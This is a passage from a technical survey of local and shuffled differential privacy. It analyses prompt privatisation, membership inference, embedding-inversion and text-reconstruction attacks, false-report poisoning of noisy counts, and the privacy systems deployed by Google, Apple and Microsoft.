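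Yoon and colleagues support their setting by training GPT-2, an older language model, to reconstruct the prompts from the vectors. They scored the reconstructions with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording reappears in order, from 0 to 1. At PPFT's setting, the score was below 0.25 on the Pri-DDX questions. The attacker recovered 10% of patients' symptoms, 1% of their medical history and under 1% of their ages. It got the patient's sex right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For PrivacyRestore, the attacker recovered 36% of symptoms and 33% of medical history.

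When Yoon and colleagues trained the attacker on noisy vectors, its score rose to 0.44, compared with up to 0.72 against PrivacyRestore. Part of that score comes from standard phrases such as "presents the symptoms of", and the reconstructed patients often had the wrong age, sex and illnesses. Averaging 16 vectors instead of four cut the score to 0.18 but lowered accuracy on the legal questions from 90% to 76%.

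PPFT protects only the prompt. The server writes the answer in plain text, so in a medical test it can read the diagnosis but not the symptoms.

### Ordinary local privacy on text

Ordinary local privacy must make every pair of words hard to tell apart. *BRR* (2021), which develops metric privacy for text on phones, argues that this would require extreme amounts of noise. At ε = 10, randomised response over a vocabulary of 400,000 words keeps a word 5% of the time and otherwise replaces it with a random one. Keeping half of the words requires ε = 12.9 per word.

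*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) randomises letters instead, because there are far fewer letters than words. With randomised response over 26 letters and an ε of 4 per letter, for example, each letter has a 69% chance of staying the same. A five-letter word then keeps three or four correct letters on average, but keeps all five only 15% of the time. A language model can often guess an ordinary word from the remaining letters and the context, but an unfamiliar surname or an account number is much harder to guess.

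The paper tested this idea on emails and clinical notes, using Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini. The models recovered sensitive details about as rarely as they recovered random words, and recovered other words much more often. The paper also compared the method with word-level noise and with software that finds and removes names. Unlike that software, the method doesn't have to identify which words are sensitive. A five-letter word at these example settings would still use a local ε of 20, so the protection depends on what the models can recover as well as on the formal bound.

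### Why useful accuracy comes with a large ε

In the most accurate experiments, the local ε implied by the metric guarantee is very large. For answers and Yelp ratings, STAMP was nearly as accurate as without noise when ε was 250 for its most protected words. Directions are at most 2 apart, so this gives a local ε of 500 for one word. At a local ε of 20, randomised response over 400,000 words would leave 99.9% of words unchanged. A device could therefore send almost all of a text unchanged and still satisfy a much stronger formal guarantee than STAMP's.

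Tian and colleagues defend using a large ε per word by saying that vectors with 768 dimensions need it, and that their method makes better use of whatever privacy budget a designer chooses. This argument supports comparing methods, but it doesn't justify the level of protection. The comparisons also need care, because *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that ε is hard to compare across methods that use different distances. *BRR* adds that matching methods by how often words come back unchanged doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either.

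Yoon and colleagues argue that the noise at a small ε can obscure the meaning of high-dimensional vectors, and they note that their attacker reconstructed little even at ε = 75. As with the word vectors discussed earlier, typical outputs reveal much less than the worst case allows. In STAMP's strictest setting, ε is 50 for the most protected words. For two words with unrelated, perpendicular vectors, the noisy direction is then typically about 25 times as likely under the true word as under the other, while the worst-case bound is e^71. Accuracy on Yelp ratings at that setting was only 36%, compared with 58% without noise. Raising ε to 250 brought accuracy to 56%, but the typical ratio there exceeds 10^30.

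For PPFT, the typical ratio between two unrelated vectors is only about 240, because the noise is nearly 14 times as long as the vector it is added to. But the ratios multiply over the 27 vectors in a prompt, to more than 10^60. An attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to two unrelated prompts could therefore tell which one Alice sent almost every time, even though an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the prompt may fail to reconstruct it, as GPT-2 mostly did.

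## Attacks: what leaks in practice and how false reports distort results

A privacy proof limits what any attacker can learn, even one who knows everyone else's data, while an attack experiment measures what one attacker learned from one dataset. A successful attack gives a lower bound on leakage, because ε must be large enough to permit it. Suppose an attacker correctly identifies 40% of the people in a training set and wrongly flags 5% of those outside it. With δ = 0, ε must be at least ln(40/5), or about 2.1. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

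### Membership inference against local and central noise

Membership inference means guessing whether a given record was in a model's training set. Bernau, Robl and colleagues, in *Comparing local and central differential privacy using membership inference attacks*, trained the same networks with central and with local noise and then attacked both. They used four datasets:

- 10,000 hospital stays with about 6,000 yes/no features each, from which the network predicted the main procedure
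- 8,000 shopping baskets covering 600 products, which it sorted into customer groups
- up to 3,651 photographs of 20 to 100 people, whom it had to recognise
- artificial baskets whose training and test records followed different patterns

For central privacy, noise was added to the gradients. For local privacy, every feature of every record was randomised separately, and the model was trained on the noisy records. A record's local ε is the sum of the ε values of its features, so a basket with 600 product features and an ε of 1 per product has a total ε of 600.

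The attacker could see the trained network's parameters and its internal response to each record. For half of the data, the attacker also knew which records were in the training set. Bernau and colleagues scored the attack by average precision, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The table shows the scores for baskets sorted into 50 customer groups, from the least noise to the most. Without noise, the score was 0.67.

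| Central ε | Attack score | Local ε per product | Local ε per basket | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88.1 | 0.58 | 3 | 1,800 | 0.61 |
| 4.1 | 0.56 | 2 | 1,200 | 0.58 |
| 1.8 | 0.54 | 1 | 600 | 0.54 |
| 1.2 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 300 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.51 |

On these baskets, local and central noise gave similar accuracy at similar attack scores, though local noise did better when there were only 10 or 20 customer groups. The results were also close on the hospital records, but even the weakest local noise cut the attack score from 0.77 to 0.52, so only central noise gave scores in between. Central noise was clearly better on the photographs of 50 people. On the artificial baskets, local noise gave higher accuracy because randomising the training records made them look more like the test records.

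The attack scores for the artificial baskets are not reliable evidence about membership. With ten customer groups, the attack scored 0.97 at a central ε of 0.4, but an attacker relying on membership alone could not score above about 0.60 at that ε. The training and test records followed different patterns, so the attacker could tell them apart even if the network had memorised nothing.

### How this fits with the proofs

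In the proofs, central noise gives much higher accuracy than local noise at the same ε. Bernau and colleagues instead compare accuracy at the same attack score, where the local ε is hundreds of times larger than the central ε.

The large local ε did so little damage partly because the attacker saw only the finished network. Local ε limits what someone can learn from Alice's noisy record, whereas the network combines thousands of records, which help to hide one another. A collector who holds the records can learn much more. At ε = 1 per product, 73% of the entries in a noisy basket are correct. If the collector has narrowed Alice's basket to two possibilities that differ in 100 products, her noisy record will match the true one on about 73 of those products and the other on about 27, so the collector will almost always pick the right one. The attack score of 0.54 is therefore little evidence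 of protection from the collector, which is the main reason to add noise on the device.

The central ε holds against an attacker who sees every training update and knows every other record, a much stronger attacker than the one in the experiment.

Bernau and colleagues conclude that designers should consider local noise despite its large ε. That is reasonable if the only concern is what the published model reveals, but the experiment doesn't show that a local ε of 600 protects people from whoever holds their reports.

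The results also depend on the details of the test. *Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, tested an attacker who saw only the network's predictions. On the hospital records, local noise came close to stopping that attack only at ε = 0.1 per feature. In the later version, at ε = 3, a better-informed attacker did little better than guessing. One likely reason is that the later networks stopped training once their test error stopped improving, so they memorised less detail that an attacker could exploit.

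### Language models that restore sanitised text

When noise is added to each word separately, the words that survive can help a reader guess the ones that changed. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, tested how well language models can do this. Their attacker knows the sanitising method and its ε and has three example texts of the same kind. They used Yelp reviews by ten authors, posts by 50 authors on a mental health forum, and emails by 28 employees of the energy company Enron. Every text in a collection got the same total ε, divided evenly among that text's words.

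The table shows how similar in meaning the texts were to the originals, and how often a classifier could identify the author, before and after GPT-4o mini tried to restore the text. The texts had been privatized with the standard procedure, which adds noise to word vectors. For the reviews, the classifier learned from texts processed in the same way as the ones whose authors it had to identify, while for the emails it learned from the originals.

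| Average ε per word | Similarity to original reviews, before / after | Review author identified, before / after | Email author identified, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 / 0.24 | 73.5% / 25.6% | 7.0% / 9.9% |
| 10 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 76.0% / 50.6% | 11.9% / 23.1% |
| 20 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 84.0% / 76.5% | 14.7% / 29.5% |
| No noise | 1 | 95.0% | 38.0% |

The restored texts were closer in meaning to the originals in nearly every test. The gain was larger for SanText, which draws replacements from a fixed vocabulary. On the mental health posts at ε = 1, similarity rose from 0.45 to 0.68. Someone with the original posts could try to match each one to its sanitised version by ranking all of about 700 candidates by similarity. The correct version ranked about 53rd on average before restoration and about 13th after it. Examples from the emails suggest that ε matters so much because the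 models tended to build a plausible story around wrong words when it was small, but had enough correct words to work from when it was larger.

Restoration had a mixed effect on author identification. Restoring the emails doubled the classifier's success at ε = 10 and 20. But a classifier trained on noisy emails did about as well or better without restoration, at 28.4% for ε = 10 and 33.3% for ε = 20. Training it requires knowing only the sanitising method and ε, which the restoring attacker also knows. On the reviews, restoration made authors harder to identify, probably because the language model replaced their phrasing with its own.

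Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest running a language model over sanitised text as an extra layer of protection. This helps only if the rewriting happens before the text reaches the collector, because a collector who holds the noisy reviews can train on them and, at ε = 1, would identify the author 73.5% of the time. Open models that a person could run on their own machine restored meaning about as well as the commercial ones.

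### Recovering words from noisy vectors

Search engines and chatbots often store a text as a single vector, and attackers can train a program to turn the vector back into words. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) counted how often the Vec2text attack recovered sensitive words, mostly names, from vectors with Laplace noise. They also tested how useful the noisy vectors remained by comparing them with people's judgements of sentence similarity and by using them to search for answers to financial questions.

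| Metric ε | Sensitive words recovered, general sentences | Similarity score | Sensitive words recovered, financial texts | Search score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 29 | 13% | 11 |
| 10 | 22% | 61 | 35% | 22 |
| 20 | 38% | 72 | 56% | 32 |
| 30 | 45% | 74 | 64% | 33 |
| 40 | 48% | 74 | 69% | 34 |
| No noise | 60% | 74 | 77% | 34 |

At ε = 20 the vectors were nearly as useful as they were without noise, but the attack still recovered well over half as many sensitive words as it did without noise. At ε = 5 the attack recovered few sensitive words, but the vectors were of little use.

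These rates understate the leakage at small ε, because Vec2text performed poorly with noise. On the general sentences, a much simpler attack that only predicts which words are present recovered 53% of sensitive words without noise, fewer than Vec2text. But it recovered more than Vec2text at ε = 5 (19% against 7%) and at ε = 10 (33% against 22%). Testing only Vec2text, the stronger attack without noise, would have underestimated the leak at ε = 5 by more than half.

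Clinical notes were more exposed than ordinary sentences. Without noise, the attack recovered 88% of words giving a patient's sex, 83% of symptoms and 70% of diseases. At ε = 10 the rates fell to 43%, 38% and 23%. The 43% is how often the attack reproduced the right word, but an attacker inferring only the patient's sex could be right at least half the time.

Tsai and colleagues propose SPARSE, a defence that adds more noise to the coordinates of the vector that carry a chosen kind of information, such as symptoms, and less to the others. On the general sentences it cut recovery from 7.4% to 4.3% at ε = 5 and kept the vectors slightly more useful, but at ε = 40 the difference in recovery was only about one percentage point. The two methods do not give the same guarantee at the same ε, because SPARSE measures distance differently and counts small differences as large ones in coordinates where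 it adds almost no noise. By Tsai and colleagues' bound, the exponent in the guarantee could be up to 1,000 times as large as under ordinary distance if some coordinate were scored as carrying none of the chosen information.

### Finding a sender after shuffling

Shuffling removes names, but a message's content can still identify its sender. The simplest example in *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (2025) is an anonymous ballot with a value that only one voter could have chosen.

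However well the shuffler mixes the ballots, an attacker will find that one with certainty, as the same paper points out.

*Mutual Information Bounds in the Shuffle Model* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025) gives a formula for less extreme cases in which devices add no noise. The attacker weights each message by how much more likely Alice is to send it than an average participant is. Suppose Alice writes in Welsh half the time, and 100 of a million shuffled messages are in Welsh. Each of those 100 messages then has about a 0.5% chance of being Alice's, up from one in a million before the attacker looked at the language. If everyone writes alike, the weights are equal and the attacker learns nothing about which message is hers.

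Shuffling without local noise gives no protection against an attacker who knows everyone else's data, because the attacker can subtract that data from the batch and recover Alice's value exactly. When n people's devices each add noise with a local ε of ε₀, Su and colleagues show that the batch reveals at most about (e^ε₀ − 1)/(2n) nats about Alice's value, even to that attacker. A fair yes/no answer carries 0.69 nats. With ε₀ = 4 and a million people, the bound is about 0.00003 nats. It limits the average leakage, so it doesn't replace the worst-case guarantee of differential privacy.

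The batch reveals at most 2ε₀ nats about which message is Alice's, and this limit doesn't shrink as the crowd grows. Suppose the attacker knows that Alice is the only one of a million people whose true answer is yes. At ε₀ = 4, about 18,000 others will falsely report yes, and Alice's message is almost certainly among the yeses. The attacker has narrowed the candidates for her message from a million to about 18,000 without learning anything new about her answer. This matters if the messages contain other information or if the attacker can link them to other data.

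If the shuffler colludes with the collector, they know who sent each message, and only the noise from Alice's own device protects her. Erlingsson and colleagues note that this local guarantee holds even if everyone else conspires against her, as long as her device follows the protocol and uses good random numbers. In the shuffled million-person count, however, her device adds so little noise that the colluding parties would almost always learn her true answer. Erlingsson and colleagues also assume that nobody can match messages to senders by watching network traffic, but a collector might be able to do this without the shuffler's help.

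### Why a false report counts for more than an honest one

The noise that hides honest answers also hides lies, and the collector's correction for the noise magnifies them. In randomised response, the collector subtracts a fixed amount from the number of reported yeses and divides the result by 2p − 1, where p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) is the probability of a truthful report. One extra reported yes therefore raises the estimate by

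1/(2p − 1) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

In binary randomised response at ε = 1, changing one report from no to yes raises the estimated number of yes answers by about 2.2. If an honest person's true answer changes from no to yes, the estimate rises by only 1 on average, because the probability that their device reports yes rises by only 2p − 1, where p is the probability that it reports the true answer. A liar can ignore the randomiser and always report yes.

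Suppose 10,000 of the million people in the running example do this, and 3,000 of them would truthfully have said yes. The estimate rises by about 12,800, more than 13 times the noise's standard deviation of 960. If the same people lied to a trusted collector, the count would rise by 7,000.

The factor grows with the number of categories. With k possible answers, the collector divides by the gap between the probability of reporting the true answer and that of reporting any particular other one. The gap is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + k − 1), so one report adds

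(e^ε + k − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

people to the category it names.

| Possible answers | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 96 | 6.8 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 952 | 59 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9,509 | 583 | 7.8 |

At ε = 1 with 1,000 categories, 100 liars can make an answer that nobody gave look as if 58,000 people had given it. With other encodings, the inflation factor grows more slowly with the number of categories, k. If each device sends a list of k bits and randomises each bit with ε/2, the inflation factor per category is about 4.1 at ε = 1, however many categories there are. But a liar can inflate many categories at once, unless the collector rejects reports that an honest device would almost never produce. The next section covers the checks that Apple's system makes on incoming reports.

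Gradients are the most exposed to false reports. With a million parameters and ε = 1, the PrivUnit randomiser makes each report about 2,500 times as long as the longest gradient. A dishonest device can point its report in any direction, and an honest device could have sent the same report. In a group of a million devices, 400 dishonest ones that all report the same direction can move the average as much as all the others together could.

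Metric noise on a location or a number needs no such correction, because each report already equals the true value on average. The collector must still accept reports well outside the range of true values, so a liar can send an extreme one.

### Flooding a shuffled count

Shuffling nearly removes the magnification of a false report in a one-message count, because devices use a much larger local ε. At ε = 8.4 the factor is less than 1.001. The greater danger is that an anonymous person can send more than one message. The main example in *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a very accurate counting protocol in which each device sends its answer along with a random number of +1 and −1 noise messages. A dishonest participant can send up to about as many extra +1 messages as there are participants, and the collector cannot tell them from noise,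 so one person can shift a count over a million people by as much as a million.

Some protocols fix the number of messages per person, so the collector can tell from the total that there are extra messages. But it cannot tell which ones to discard, so the whole result is lost. The shuffler could check each sender's identity, but Wang and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a chain of anonymous relays. One existing protocol for counting categories attaches signatures that prove a message is authorised without revealing who sent it. It works only when everyone sends a fixed number of messages with a limited set of possible values.

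Wang and colleagues propose a more general defence that runs the same count on groups of different sizes.

1. The protocol arranges people in a tree, with small groups at the bottom that merge in pairs until one group contains everyone.
2. Every group has its own shuffler and produces its own noisy count. Half of ε goes to the top group, and the lower levels share the rest.
3. The collector compares each group's count with the sum of the counts of its two halves. If the gap is larger than noise could explain, it replaces the group's count with that sum.

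A flood of messages in the top group then stands out against the smaller groups, unless the dishonest person floods those too. Dishonest people can also weaken privacy by adding no noise, so honest devices add extra noise to make up for an assumed number of dishonest ones.

If nobody cheats, the error is of the same order as in the original protocol. With one dishonest participant, it is of order log³ n at a fixed ε, and each additional one adds the same amount. Each person sends on the order of log n messages, instead of barely more than one. These figures omit constants, but for a million people log³ n is about 2,600, while plain randomised response has a typical error of 960 at ε = 1 and gives a single dishonest participant almost no influence. At that size, the defence may not be better than local privacy.

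For a million people and δ = 10⁻⁸, the recommended smallest group has about 250 members, which requires nearly 8,000 shufflers. The proof also assumes that the dishonest participants would be a minority even if they were all in one smallest group, which allows about 130 in a million people. The guarantee would not apply if the share of fake accounts were close to the 11% to 20% estimated for X. No defence of this kind can stop people from each giving one false but valid answer.

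### Dishonest participants in shuffled training

Many defences for federated learning discard updates that lie far from the others or point in an unusual direction. Others keep a trust score for each participant across rounds. Noise makes honest updates look unusual too, and shuffling removes the identities that a trust score needs. *RAIN* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method designed to work with both noise and shuffling.

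Each device clips its update, adds Gaussian noise and keeps only the sign of each number, so a million parameters become a million bits. It splits the bits into two random-looking parts and sends one to each of two servers. The servers jointly shuffle the hidden updates, then count how many signs in each differ from a reference direction computed from about 100 public examples. They give less weight to updates that differ more. Authentication codes reveal whether anyone dropped or changed an update along the way, which an ordinary shuffler could do unnoticed.

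Li and colleagues report that their method reaches 87.6% accuracy on the MNIST digits at ε = 10, against 80.6% for Camel, the three-server method from the section on noisy gradients. Camel's own paper gives 84.8% at the same ε, so the gain may be closer to three points than seven. Accuracy stayed above 80% when most clients were malicious. The checks caught every tampering attempt in their tests, and their method needed up to 90 times less communication than earlier shuffled systems.

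The method depends on the two servers not colluding, since together they could reassemble each person's noisy signs. It also depends on the 100 public examples. When most participants are dishonest, the servers rely on the reference direction to tell good updates from bad ones, so someone has to choose the examples carefully and keep attackers from influencing them. Li and colleagues assume that attackers know the reference, so an attacker can still flip some signs in each update, as long as the number stays below the level at which the servers reduce that update's weight.

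## Deployed systems at Google, Apple and Microsoft

Between 2014 and 2017, Google, Apple and Microsoft each built local differential privacy into software that millions of people use. All three used it for counting, for example to find the most common homepages or emoji. Apple and Google have since added systems in which servers help hide each person's report, and Google now trains keyboard models on raw data inside protected hardware.

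### RAPPOR in the Chrome browser

Malicious software often changes a browser's homepage without the owner's consent, and Google wanted to know which pages it was setting. A homepage can identify or embarrass its owner. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes how Chrome collected noisy homepage reports every day from about 14 million people who had agreed to share usage statistics.

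Data collected daily is hard to protect with plain randomised response. At ε = ln 3, a device reports the true answer 75% of the time, so if it has reported "yes" on 75 days out of 100, the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 10⁻²⁴. RAPPOR avoids this by adding noise in two layers.

1. The browser turns the homepage into a list of 128 bits that are all 0 except for two, whose positions depend on the address.
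2. It keeps each bit with probability 25% and otherwise replaces it with a fair coin flip. It stores this noisy list and reuses it for as long as the homepage stays the same.
3. For each report it randomises the stored list again. A stored 1 becomes a reported 1 with probability 75%, and a stored 0 becomes a reported 1 with probability 50%.

The stored list limits what anyone can learn from any number of reports. If h is the number of 1s in the original list and f is the share of bits that coin flips replace, the lifetime ε is

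2h · ln((1 − f/2) / (f/2)).

With h = 2 and f = 0.75, ε is about 2.04. The third step lowers the ε of a single report to 0.53. It also prevents tracking, because a browser that sent the same noisy list every day would be easy to recognise.

The collector cannot read a homepage from a single report, so it can only test whether the totals fit a list of candidate addresses. Google tested 8,616 candidates and found statistical evidence for fewer than 0.5% of them, but these accounted for about 85% of the total. They included 31 domains that the team had not expected.

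Erlingsson and colleagues estimated that a homepage needed about 14,000 users to be detectable, and called that estimate optimistic. It looks too low for one day's reports. The standard formula for the error, which reproduces the errors in their simulation of a million reports, gives a standard deviation of about 20,800 users per homepage for Chrome. Collecting from the same people for many days would average out the noise added afresh to each report, but the stored noise alone leaves an error of about 5,100 users.

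The lifetime bound holds only if the true value doesn't change. If a browser reported its owner's age in days, it would need a new stored answer each day, and an attacker could combine them. People who use several devices also get several stored answers.

Google no longer uses RAPPOR. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the privacy consultant Ted, marks it as deprecated. By 2017 some of RAPPOR's developers had turned to PROCHLO, which uses a shuffled design.

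### Apple's emoji and new words

*Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes Apple's local differential privacy system, which covers hundreds of millions of users and is used, for example, to identify popular emoji, popular types of health data and media playback preferences in Safari. If the owner has opted in, the device randomises each event immediately, waits, and then sends a random sample of its noisy records without device identifiers or timestamps, according to MacRumors' *Here's How Apple Improves the iOS and Mac User Experience*. Apple found that "Face With Tears of Joy" was the most popular emoji among English-speaking users, at over 25%.

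New words are harder to count than emoji because nobody can list them in advance. According to settings files that outside researchers extracted from a Mac, Apple's software splits each word into five two-character fragments and attaches one of 256 "puzzle pieces", which lets the collector match fragments of the same word. The device then adds noise to a sketch, a compressed table in which many possible values share a limited number of cells.

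Apple announced its system in 2016 without publishing ε. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues studied the system by decompiling the code, following it as it ran, and changing the settings to see what happened. They found that each record had an ε of 1 or 2, but a device could send several records a day.

| Data | ε per record | Records per day | ε per day |
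|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The allowance renewed every day with no lifetime limit, so a month of use could reach ε = 480 by simple addition. Tang and colleagues praised Apple for showing that local privacy was feasible, and asked it to publish its settings, let users choose them, and set sensible limits per day and per device.

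Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives ε = 4 for emoji and ε = 2 for health data types, each once a day. The researchers had found smaller allowances on macOS 10.12, with 1 a day for emoji and 2 a week for health types. For two kinds of Safari report, the overview gives ε = 4 up to twice a day, or 8 a day in total. Ted lists 16 a day for one of them, which detects whether people want videos to play automatically, so either the settings or the documents have changed. Ted also lists 16 a day for new words.

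Ted lists the system as currently in use and notes that Apple also removes identifiers and shuffles the reports, so the central ε is probably smaller than these local figures.

### Microsoft's app statistics

Microsoft wanted to measure how long people use each app. RAPPOR's stored answers don't suit this because usage changes slightly all the time, and each new value would need a new stored answer. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017) proposes single-bit reports and methods for repeated collection. Microsoft deployed them on millions of devices, starting with Windows Insiders, the volunteers who test early versions of Windows.

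A collector can estimate average app usage from one bit per device if each device sends a 1 with a probability that rises steadily with usage. Ted gives ε = 1.672 for each user over six hours. The probability would then run from 16% for an app that nobody opened to 84% for one that stayed open the whole time. With a million devices, the estimate of average usage would have a standard deviation of at most 16 seconds. If each six-hour period had its own ε of 1.672, the total for a full day would be about 6.7.

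Ted also lists this system as current. Its task is easier than RAPPOR's because it estimates one average, while RAPPOR searches thousands of candidates for rare ones.

### Apple's iconic scenes

Knowing what people usually photograph at a given place helps Apple's Photos app pick a key photo for each collection. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* explains that the team started with local privacy but could find only the most prominent signal. The team then built a different system, which has chosen key photos since iOS 16.

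1. A model on the phone labels each photo with categories such as "person" or "sky".
2. If the owner has opted in to analytics and stores precise locations with photos, the phone picks one place and category at random, such as Central Park and "person".
3. It writes this pair as a long list of bits with a single 1, and flips each bit with some probability.
4. It splits the noisy list into two shares. Each share alone looks like random numbers, but together they add up to the list.
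5. It encrypts each share with a different key and uploads both.
6. One server, the leader, decrypts and adds up all the first shares. Another, the helper, does the same with the second shares. Each publishes its total only if enough devices took part.
7. Adding the two totals gives the sum of everyone's noisy lists.

For example, a phone could split a 1 into 37, chosen at random, and 64. Someone who sees only one of these numbers learns nothing about the original value, but together they add up to 101, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 100. The same holds for sums over many phones, because the random parts cancel when the two totals are added.

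Because nobody sees individual reports, a dishonest phone could hide an absurd value in its shares and distort the totals. Apple uses Prio, which lets the two servers check together that a report is valid without reading it. Such a check can, for example, stop one phone from adding a thousand votes for a single beach. Apple doesn't specify which conditions it checks.

The team used cohorts of 150,000 devices and learned frequencies for 4.5 million place-category pairs, covering 1.5 million places and 100 categories, with an average of three categories per place. For smaller cohorts, the leader and the helper each add extra noise, so people don't have to trust either of them to add it.

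The central guarantee is ε = 1 with δ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, according to Ted and *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025). *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (McMillan, Javidbakht and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying design, but its ε values are hypothetical examples. Apple doesn't give the local ε. The formula from the section on shuffling also covers sums, and with 150,000 devices it allows a local ε of about 6.7. If the phones use the randomiser in McMillan and colleagues' appendix, which keeps a 1 half the time and rarely turns a 0 into a 1, the standard deviation is about 28 people per pair. With purely local noise at ε = 1 it would be about 740, so only the most photographed scenes would stand out.

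If one party obtained both keys, it could read every phone's noisy list, and people would have only the weak local guarantee. Apple's article doesn't name the operators of the two servers. The ε = 1 covers only a single histogram, and the team left accounting across several histograms as future work.

McMillan and colleagues propose a way to limit total privacy loss. The phone's operating system would hold a fixed privacy budget for each analysis and for each type of data, and refuse any query that would exceed it. The phone would also send the servers the minimum size of a group whose total they may publish. An analyst's mistake would then make the statistics worse but wouldn't weaken anyone's privacy. These protections still rely on the phone's software, which Apple writes.

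### Choosing synthetic emails for Apple Intelligence

In 2025 Apple described how it uses noisy reports to improve the language models behind Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Apple says it doesn't train these models on users' private data, but it needs to know what real requests and emails look like, and it learns this in two ways.

For short requests, such as the descriptions people type to generate a custom emoji, Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of text. In this form of randomised response, a device may answer truthfully, name a different fragment or report no match.

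Emails are too long and varied for this method, so Apple starts with text that no user wrote.

1. A language model writes many synthetic emails on different topics, for example an invitation to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30.
2. Apple computes an embedding for each one, a vector that captures its topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have opted in.
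3. Each device computes embeddings for a few recent emails and finds the synthetic one that is closest to them.
4. It reports its choice with noise, and Apple learns which synthetic emails devices chose most often.
5. The winners become training or test data, or the starting point for another round, in which the tennis email might become one about soccer.

Each phone reports only one choice from a list, so it doesn't have to hide a whole email or gradient. This avoids the main difficulty of training on noisy records. The method can miss topics that the language model didn't write about, although repeated rounds should help.

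Apple has disclosed that participation is optional, that reports carry no IP address or Apple Account identifier, and that hundreds of people must use the same term before it becomes discoverable. It has not published ε, δ, the number of devices or how often it may ask the same device. The threshold alone doesn't determine ε. If it is 300 people and equals three standard deviations of the noise, randomised response on yes/no questions would produce that noise with 10,000 devices at ε = 0.96, or with a million devices at ε = 4.6. Devices answer "anonymously", but Apple doesn't explain whether a shuffler or the two-server system combines their answers.

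Apple's legal page of 14 September 2026 refers to "privacy-preserving techniques" for collecting aggregate trends from people who share analytics, but gives no parameters.

### Google's training inside verified hardware

In Google's recent system, the phone encrypts its raw training data and uploads it, and Google's servers add the noise. This is the central model, with protected hardware in place of the trusted collector. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its use for Gboard, the Android keyboard.

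The aim is to let a phone know, before it uploads anything, exactly which programs will be able to read its data.

1. A key service, which itself runs in protected hardware, gives the phone an encryption key.
2. The phone checks a public log for the key service's software and for an access policy. The policy contains the full text of the training program.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to that policy and uploads it.
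4. The key service releases the decryption key only to protected machines running the exact software the policy names.
5. The program trains the model inside those machines, adds noise and releases only noisy versions of the model.

If a training run crashed and the program repeated a step with fresh noise, Google would receive two noisy versions of the same result, which together reveal more than one would. The key service therefore records the last result released, and a restarted program may continue only from a point after it.

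The older system computed gradients on phones and combined them with secure aggregation. With much effort, people could inspect the software on their phones, but they could not inspect what the servers did. The system also depended on phones being charged and connected at the right moment. In training a Japanese model, 20.5 million available devices never received work, and another 6.5 million started but never finished.

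| | Older system | Verified hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: contributing devices | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million in about 6 days |
| English model: most rounds one device could join, out of 5,000 | 8 | 3 |
| English model: fewest rounds between a device's contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| English model: relative noise needed for the same privacy | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The noise is lower because the program has all the data in advance, so it can use every device equally often and space each device's contributions as far apart as possible. This scheduling matters because the training method is related to DP-SGD, but the noise in later rounds partly cancels the noise in earlier ones.

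In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, people typed as fast with the new English model as with the one in production, and corrected its suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months. Daly and colleagues report cutting the privacy budget to a third, from 0.641 to 0.215, but these figures are in zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant whose parameter grows roughly with the square of ε. By the standard conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε falls from about 8.3 to about 4.7. The models had at most 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues expect much larger ones to need graphics processors inside the protected machines.

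Privacy now depends mainly on trusting the chips. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, about a related system, makes its guarantees conditional on hardware from AMD, Intel and others working correctly. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current protected hardware has security limitations, and that an observer might learn something from a program's outward behaviour, such as its timing. If an attacker broke the protection, they could read the raw training data, because the phones add no noise. In a two-server system, each person's local noise would remain even if the operators colluded.

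The guarantee also depends on phones checking the log correctly and on someone reading the published programs. While a program runs, Google can supply some settings and private code for processing each user's data. Neither appears in the log, so an auditor has to confirm from the published program that no choice of them could weaken the guarantee. In one published example, the program caps the zero-concentrated differential privacy budget at 0.58. The encryption keys also expire, but the key service enforces expiry only on a best-effort basis.

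Google uses the same components for statistics. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes a version in which a language model inside the protected machines summarises how people use AI features before the system publishes noisy totals. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) combines protected hardware with cryptographic secure aggregation, which should make the guarantee depend less on the chips.

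### Where metric privacy is missing

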